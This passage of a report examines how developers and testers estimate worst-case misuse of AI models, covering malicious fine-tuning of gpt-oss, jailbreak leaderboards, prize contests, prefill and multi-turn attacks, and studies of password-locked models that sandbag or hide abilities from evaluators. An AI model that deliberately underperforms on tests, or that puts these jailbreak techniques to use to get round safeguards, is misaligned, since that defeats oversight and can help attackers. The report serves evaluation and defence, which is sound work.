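where compliance is the chance that the model goes along with prompt x, and accuracy is the chance that an answer is right if it does. Jailbreaks mostly work by raising compliance, which cannot exceed 1. If accuracy is at most c for every prompt in P, then V(P) is also at most c, however good the jailbreak. Developers try to estimate c by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

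The limit applies to a single answer, so an attacker who can recognise a right one may still get it by trying many times.

The argument assumes that the model cooperates fully, but a model that never refuses could still deliberately give poor answers, which is called sandbagging. The argument also assumes that training has not left a suppressed ability behind, as unlearning often does. If some prompt can restore that ability, the measured c is too low.

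The testers' prompts and tools must also be as good as the attacker's, because c is a maximum over prompts. This brings back the problem of searching all possible texts, but in an easier form. Testers don't have to trick a cooperative model, and they already know many ways to improve its work, such as giving it solved examples, software tools or more time. Some prompts, however, supply the ability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of a translation request that includes a French–English dictionary, and would not count success with that prompt as the model's own ability. An attacker could still use a dictionary, so a test should include any material the attacker is likely to have.

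Finally, the test has to be close to the real task and large enough that a run of failures means something.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this argument when it decided to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone, including an attacker, can download and fine-tune the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used what they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed the attacker has technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

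They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on the science questions of GPQA. Then they trained for ability in two fields:

- In biology, the model learned to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The material included public question sets, questions written with biosecurity specialists, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
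- In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden text. It had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

One of the biology tests shows why testing the released model would have been misleading. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After malicious fine-tuning, the model outscored the experts on these questions, but it still scored below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

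Wallace and colleagues compared these results with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a model the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

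In cybersecurity, training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

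Wallace and colleagues tried to get closer to the true ceiling in cybersecurity with several other methods, such as training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would be risky for someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

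The paper also gives reasons why the result may be too low. The researchers had limited training data and simple tools. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might put it back. Restoring it might not bring quick gains, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way.

The model's failures in cybersecurity were mostly general ones, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these. OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so someone using the same model with newer methods may exceed a ceiling measured with 2025 methods.

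### Tests with weaker or no safeguards in 2026

Developers can also test a less restricted version of a closed model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that the company ran its tests for catastrophic risk on Mythos. Anthropic also released version 5.2 in these two forms.

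Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For that risk, the case for releasing Fable therefore has to rest on its safeguards, not on a lack of capability. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, so it can still argue from a lack of capability there. But "more permissive" safeguards may still cause refusals, so a low score is evidence of the capability ceiling only if refusals did not cause it.

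The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of whether models could take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has stronger security than an earlier one that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April, and the institute did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

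GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

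The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the test measures what they can do rather than what a user could get from the public product. OpenAI can no longer argue that the Astra models are unable to attack a network like this one, at least when nobody is defending it. Sol's failures are evidence that Sol is unable to, but only on this network and with the tools it had.

OpenAI reports that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Multiplying the compliance rates these figures imply by the accuracy measured in the institute's test would not give a user's chance of success, because the two tests use different tasks and an attacker would choose the jailbreaks that work.

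### Models with a hidden ability

A low score without refusals could mean that the model is unable to do the task or that it is not trying. Recent models sometimes act differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an automated judge linked internal signs that the model recognised a test to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts. The audits examined behaviour rather than ability, and cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the recognition changed what the model did. The figure is not evidence that Mythos hid an ability, but it makes full cooperation harder to assume.

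Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a hidden ability to find out whether testers would notice it. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. Because the password is part of the prompt, the score with the password is a lower bound on what prompts can achieve, and any estimated ceiling below that score is too low.

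A few good demonstrations usually restored the ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject often restored the ability in others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the lock did not cover worked poorly.

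The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the weaker model Llama 7B as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password. More examples did not close the gap. This is a serious problem when testers know less than the model, because they may have no good answers to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

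Testers who can recognise a good answer but cannot write one can use reinforcement learning. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors in code, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. In mathematics, a model that imitated the very weak Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

Abilities hidden by password locks may also be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. In a toy task, very small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

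### The Elicitation Game and its retests

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared ways of restoring hidden abilities and introduced a kind of model whose abilities are harder to restore. These "circuit-broken" models are password-locked, then trained further so that their internal activations change when the password is missing. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, while activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

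Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the same two kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. The table shows the models' accuracy without the password.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
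| Opening of the answer supplied | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

Five examples in the prompt did much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model they recovered less than half as much as the best method. No method was best on all four models, so a tester estimating the ceiling should try several and keep the highest result.

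The results of fine-tuning also varied a great deal between runs. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it on four demonstrations. Its average score on a set of school science questions was 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs. A single run could easily have given a ceiling that was far too low. The small number of demonstrations may explain part of this variation, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

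Le and colleagues found a more serious failure in a circuit-broken model they built. On eleven ordinary password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between the scores without and with the password. On the circuit-broken model, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. With the password, its accuracy was still within four percentage points of the original model's. A tester without the password would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to do the task, although it needed only that short prompt.

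Le and colleagues propose reference-grafting, which replaces one component of the model's activations with the value it has when the model answers honestly. It matched fine-tuning on the eleven password-locked models and needed only a few examples of honest behaviour. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model preferred, but the figure was 35% when they required coherent text. The choice of measure can therefore make the estimated ceiling too high, even when the attempt to restore the ability mostly failed.

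### A blind test with sandbagging models

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which (Cedar and Oak) underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two.

The second team classified only one of the five models correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of activations. Even when allowed to train the models, it got only two right. Prompting was unreliable, partly because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model convincingly.

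Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the demonstration had to come from the task being tested. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other subjects did not help. The team ran out of time to train Oak on those challenges, and wrongly concluded that it was not sandbagging. The researchers later confirmed that this training would have worked.

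Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero but restored no capability, and scores on most of the tests went down. Earlier studies had more success, often with training data closer to the test questions. For helpful-only testing, the result shows that a model can stop refusing and still perform below its ability. A developer who relies on the inability argument should therefore also train the helpful-only model on examples of the task itself.

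### Ceilings that are too high or too low

The estimated ceiling is too high if fine-tuning teaches the model something new. On the hacking challenges, the password raised Oak's score by 13 percentage points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points could come from a new skill or from an existing one that the password did not fully bring out. In tic-tac-toe, training took most of the models close to a perfect score, including those with no hidden ability. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

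The way testers choose results can add to the error. Taylor and colleagues kept the training checkpoint at which each model scored best on the test, which favours lucky results.

For a developer who wants an upper bound, this error is on the safe side. It may lead to unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but it does not make a dangerous model look harmless. It does make it harder to tell whether a model has been sandbagging, because honest models improve too. One of the honest models in the blind test gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

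The estimated ceiling is too low if fine-tuning damages the model or fails to bring out the hidden ability. In the blind test, training against refusals lowered the models' scores. Underestimating the ceiling is the dangerous error, because an attacker with a good jailbreak could get better performance from the original model.

Testers can check for damage by measuring the model's performance on harmless tasks before and after training, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPQA. To check for newly taught skills, they can give the same training to a model they know has no hidden skills. A gain of similar size in that model suggests the training taught the skill. Neither check would have revealed the ability that stayed hidden in the circuit-broken model.

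### From output to harm

Even an accurate ceiling on a model's output can overstate the harm the model enables. Someone who receives perfect instructions may misunderstand them or lack the equipment, materials or manual skill to carry them out. A model can therefore score as well as an expert on written questions while adding little to what a novice can do.

A model that fails at a complete attack may still supply the one step that a skilled team is missing, and a test in which the model works alone would not show this. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used are harmless stand-ins for such difficult steps. They show whether the model can help with each step, but not how many more people would complete the whole task with its help. Measuring that would require a trial in which some people attempt a harmless version of the task with the model and others without it.

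## Tests of live products

Someone who wants dangerous help from a deployed model has to get past the product's filters and account controls as well as the model's refusal training. Testers can measure how hard that is by attacking the product as ordinary customers, which tests all the safeguards together.

The drawback is that customers often cannot tell which layer stopped an attack, and the company may change any layer during the test. Burges Salmon, a law firm, summarises a case in which CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, after which the result no longer described the product on sale.

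Government testers sometimes have more access than customers do. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the UK AI Security Institute could use helpful-only versions of the models and other things that OpenAI doesn't sell. This access helps testers find weaknesses, but the time they take with it doesn't show how long an outsider would need.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues attacked them as a customer could, through the companies' APIs. Some building blocks of the attacks are designed for the system prompt or earlier turns, which API customers can often write, but the methodology also describes every attack as a single user message with optional follow-ups.

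The 67 building blocks consist of:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a document
- 21 additions, such as a persona or an appeal to authority
- 17 transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-up messages, sent after the model's first answer

An attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand, using building blocks that tend to work in practice but not tailoring the combinations to any model or domain.

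The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would be harmful whoever asked, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Trying all 1,500 combinations on every request and all four products would have taken over two million attempts, so the researchers tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others. If it passed both rounds, they ran it on all 72, where it needed a 75% success rate to count as a universal jailbreak. A combination that works exactly 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, so the early rounds eliminate few combinations that would qualify.

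| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 (estimate) |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On average, someone with the red-teamer's experience would need between one and two tries, while a random searcher would need about 16. The $58 is therefore the price for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but doesn't know which building blocks work.

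The experts' choices mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more reliably. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable product, the two pools' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

A product's defences can differ greatly between domains. Neither pool contained a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the expert pool contained ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain.

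The researchers also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak. Grok's interface blocked over 80% of the biological requests before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or hacking. Gemini's interface showed a similar contrast. The simplest explanation is that both companies filtered biology heavily and the other domains little. Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request in all five domains, so these baseline tests could not measure how its underlying model would have responded.

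### What the leaderboard counts as a success

A count of zero universal jailbreaks doesn't mean that every attack failed, because a combination that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count. Even without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one apparently harmful answer to one of the 36 technical cyber requests when the researchers sent each request ten times. The grader may have been wrong, but the case shows how a universal jailbreak differs from V(P), which a single successful prompt can raise.

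Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer counted as harmful only if all three passed it. Timm and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

Because of these misses, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If the graders missed the same share of harmful answers for every attack, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score

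0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023 = 69%

and would not count as universal. It would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the harmful answers, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. The misses can't really be spread this evenly, since ten expert combinations did pass on Grok 4.3 in biology. But some universal jailbreaks may well have gone uncounted, especially in that domain.

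Timm and colleagues note that the graders' errors do not change the order of the products. That is reasonable when comparing 385 finds with none, but less reassuring when asking whether the products with no finds have any universal jailbreaks.

The researchers mostly ran the models at high reasoning settings, which usually make them harder to jailbreak, and describe this as a conservative choice. It avoids making a product look weaker than it is, but it can underestimate the worst case, because an attacker can choose a lower setting wherever the interface offers one. In the first round, at least, they tested Fable 5 and Sol at a medium setting.

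### Pricing a jailbreak that nobody found

The averages of $58 and $278 are simple: the researchers divided what they spent on a product by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This doesn't work when they found none, so they also built a model of a thrifty attacker. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs the survivors on more requests, up to a total of 103, to confirm that they are reliable. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

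price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × correction for near-duplicates

The number 103 comes from a power calculation. A test of that size has about a 5% chance of accepting a combination whose true success rate is 75%, and about an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%.

To get the number of combinations per success, the researchers weight each combination by its estimated chance of passing both the short test and the long one, then divide the number of combinations by the sum of the weights. If the weights of 1,000 combinations add up to 50, the attacker tries an average of 20 combinations per success. Suppose that a tenth of all combinations pass the short test and each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, and the expected cost of a success is $0.05 × 17.5 × 20 = $17.50.

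The correction raises the cost when the successful combinations share most of their building blocks, on the grounds that ten variations on one trick amount to a single weakness. That makes sense for judging how easily a developer could fix the problem. But an attacker who draws at random from the pool is just as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks, so the correction probably doesn't belong in an estimate of that attacker's costs.

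When no combination succeeds, the weights add up to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace the zero with about 3 (exactly −ln(0.05)), because a pool that would contain three universal jailbreaks on average still has a 5% chance of containing none. With 1,000 combinations, the attacker therefore has to try at least 333 per success. At 5 cents per attempt, and with no combination passing the short test, the formula gives a minimum cost of 0.05 × 8 × 333 = $133.

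The published minimum of $14,200 is hard to reconcile with this formula. The figure is the same in all 12 combinations of product and domain where the researchers found nothing, although the companies charge different prices. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the short test and makes all 103 attempts every time, which should cost far more.

Grok's results in biology allow a rough check. Its 63 universal jailbreaks at $58 each imply total spending of about $3,700. The first round alone took 40,000 attempts, so one attempt cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, the formula gives a minimum of about $240 with the short test and $3,100 without it. The appendix does not explain why the published figure of $14,200 is so much higher. FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking the products varied more than a hundredfold depends on that figure, but the ranking of the products does not.

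The minimum also applies to the average cost, so an individual attacker may pay less. If 0.3% of combinations work, about one in four attackers who try combinations at random will find a working one within 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost.

Even when jailbreaks are found, the estimated cost of one depends on what the attacker has to do. For Grok in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, apparently the spending in that domain divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The appendix estimates that a thrifty attacker who needs one confirmed jailbreak would pay $206, or $954 without the short test. All three figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The announcement also warns that they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

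### What no successes in 1,000 draws can rule out

If a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to about 5% when p is 0.3%, so if the draws find no universal jailbreak, the upper limit on p is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n draws without a success is about 3/n.

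The building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The product could therefore have hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks even though the test found none. More testing would lower this limit slowly. After 100,000 draws with no jailbreaks found, up to 3,000 could remain. To rule out even one at the same confidence, testers would have to try 95 million of the 100 million combinations.

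For an attacker who searches at random, the share of combinations that are jailbreaks matters more than the number of jailbreaks. If 300,000 of 100 million combinations are jailbreaks, the attacker needs about 333 tries on average to find one. The number becomes important when the attacker can search promising combinations first.

The 0.3% limit also depends on how the researchers sampled combinations. They divided the draws evenly among the 23 core strategies and chose everything else uniformly at random, subject to the rules on valid combinations. The limit therefore applies to an average in which each strategy counts equally, even if one allows ten times as many valid combinations as another. That average equals the share of all combinations that work, and so gives the figure of 300,000, only if the strategies allow about equally many combinations or work about equally well.

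Each strategy received only about 43 of the 1,000 random draws. Finding nothing in 43 draws is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.7% for that strategy. A developer worried about one kind of attack therefore has much weaker evidence than 1,000 draws of that kind would provide.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak it samples. If it detected only half of them, because the graders missed too many harmful answers, the limit would double to 0.6%.

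The 500 expert combinations do not give such a limit, because the red-teamer did not draw them at random. But the same combinations had very high success rates against Grok and Gemini, so their complete failure against Fable 5 and Sol is good evidence that those two products resist this kind of attack much better. It is weaker evidence about attacks the red-teamer would not have thought of.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

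Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are affordable for a few requests but too expensive for thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended products, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and Sol, the two products with no finds. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

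*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers part of this gap. It tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises that don't change in response to the model almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that revise the prompt after each answer. The leaderboard's team had also tested Opus 4.8 in an earlier round and found no universal jailbreak.

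The two results are compatible because the Italian study counts individual requests, while the leaderboard counts attacks that work on most of a domain. An adaptive attack can use a new prompt for every request and succeed on some requests without producing a reusable prompt. The ten categories may also include milder harms than those on the leaderboard, and companies defend less strongly against milder harms.

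The first version of the study counted an apparent success if at least two of three judge models agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and requires agreement from four of five judges for all three tested models. The stricter rule should remove false positives but may also reject real successes, so a reader can't attribute differences in results between the two versions to the products alone.

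### Other designs measure other things

Several organisations test live products, but their results can't be converted into one another. The table shows what each test design measures and how that measurement relates to the worst case.

| Design | What it measures | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of known tricks | The share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks | A find proves that a universal jailbreak exists; no finds limit the share, but only within the set sampled |
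| Prize for a universal jailbreak | Whether anyone in a group finds one before the deadline | A find proves that one exists; no finds suggest that such people rarely succeed |
| Expert time | Hours of work until a universal jailbreak | An upper limit on the time that this team needs |
| Break rate per attempt | The average success of everything that testers sent | A lower bound on the success of the best attack, often far below it |
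| Safety index | A weighted average of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | No direct relation |

The best-known prize contests tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check inputs and outputs against written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In the first contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

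The rule of three applies to hours of work as well as to draws. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 3,000 hours would put the rate below one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The later result of one in about 3,700 hours is within that limit. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour contest would end without a winner 44% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two contests used different versions of the filters, but it shows that a contest can easily miss a jailbreak that exists.

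An hour of testing is also worth more from some people than from others, since most participants may have little chance however long they try, while a few specialists may succeed quickly. In later tests, for example, government specialists from the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, according to Burges Salmon. Anthropic changed the system's design in response. A prize contest also reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to submit, and someone who could sell a jailbreak for more than the prize has a reason not to submit it.

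The AI Security Institute records how long its own experts take to jailbreak a system. This work produced the earlier comparison, in which the time for a biological jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. The institute broke every system it tested, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

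Davies also compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks. The relationship was weak, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to companies' engineering work on safeguards. If so, a developer can't expect the next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

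The time an expert takes to break a product is a more relevant measure for a developer than a count of random combinations, because the expert may adapt and invent new methods. But it usually rests on very few observations, since a team can't discover the same jailbreak twice. The team also gets better with practice and brings tools from one test to the next. A rise in the time therefore probably understates how much the safeguards have improved, while a fall could be due to weaker safeguards or better testers.

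### Success rates per attempt

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In one it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, trying to get AI agents to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful breaks, about one in every 29 attempts. The company paid out $171,800 in prizes.

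Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures, from a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On average, participants therefore needed more than 300 messages to break GPT-6.1 Terra once and about nine to break Nemotron 3.5 Super VL once.

The average success rate per attempt depends on who makes the attempts. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. They averaged 133 breaks each, so many of the breaks probably came from people reusing methods that had already worked. If the prizes had encouraged participants to look for new methods instead, the success rate could have been lower for the same models.

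This average is a valid lower bound on the success rate of the best attack, but it can be very loose. If 98% of the attempts are useless and 2% use a jailbreak that nearly always works, the break rate is about 2%, while the best attack succeeds close to 100% of the time. Hiding the models' names makes the comparison fairer but may lower the rates further, since participants, unlike real customers, don't know which product they are attacking and can't look up which tricks work on it.

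Gray Swan also runs fixed benchmarks, using attacks from its contests. Participants may have written these attacks in response to one model's answers, but the attacks are static when the company replays them on another model. A newly released model can therefore have a low attack success rate partly because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines four public tests with one that applies common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models itself without filters, which matches what an attacker would face in each case. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score left out harmless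 requests, a model that refused everything would come top.

This balance is useful to a company choosing a model, but it hides the worst case. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 89.9. Another that refuses 95% and answers 98% scores 96, although it complies with harmful requests 50 times as often. These weights and rates are invented, but any index of this kind can give the higher score to the model that complies with more harmful requests.

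### Models from late 2026

Gray Swan's benchmarks give some of the few comparable results for the newest models. The table uses figures from reports dated 17 and 18 November 2026 and shows the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

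All three models were easier to break on biological weapons than on chemical ones. In the AI Security Institute's tests, by contrast, biology was the hardest domain, and on the leaderboard, random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either Grok or Gemini. The results may differ because this test averages over attempts, so it counts the few requests that get through even when a strong filter stops any single trick from working on most of a domain.

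Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least once about half the time, unless account controls stopped them first.

FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 9 November 2026, shows how much a result for a new model can depend on one feature of the interface. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. As with other prefill attacks, the higher figure is a lower bound only for attackers who can write that opening.

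## How the assumed attacker changes the conclusion

The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro compared two attackers who differed only in whether they could write the opening of the model's answer. Few studies isolate one assumption about the attacker this cleanly, so it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong assumption.

### Longer conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with conversations on 15 closed models. The single-message test used a fixed set of 2,006 adversarial prompts per model. In the conversations, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, splitting it into steps, adopting a persona or escalating gradually.

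The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, including a drop of 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite.

In the worst case, conversations are no safer than single messages, because anyone who can hold a conversation can also send one message and stop. That fall probably happened because Cisco's conversations were a worse attack on the Nova models than its fixed prompts were, or because they asked for different things. Either way, the study compares two collections of attacks that differ in more than conversation length.

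An attacker in a conversation also gets more chances. Five prompts drawn at random from the fixed set would succeed at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 about 10.5% of the time (1 − 0.9781^5), close to the 11.16% that Cisco measured in conversations. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives 13%, about half the measured rate. So extra chances alone might explain Claude's increase, while GPT-5.4 also seems to have been vulnerable to something the attacker learned or built up during the conversation. This check is rough because an attacker in a conversation usually pursues one request instead of five unrelated ones.

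Sampling error is a smaller problem. The study counts 6,986 conversational attacks, but they come from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. Treating each conversation as a single observation widens the margin of error on Claude's 11.16% from about 3 points to about 6, but the increase from 2.19% is still too large to be chance.

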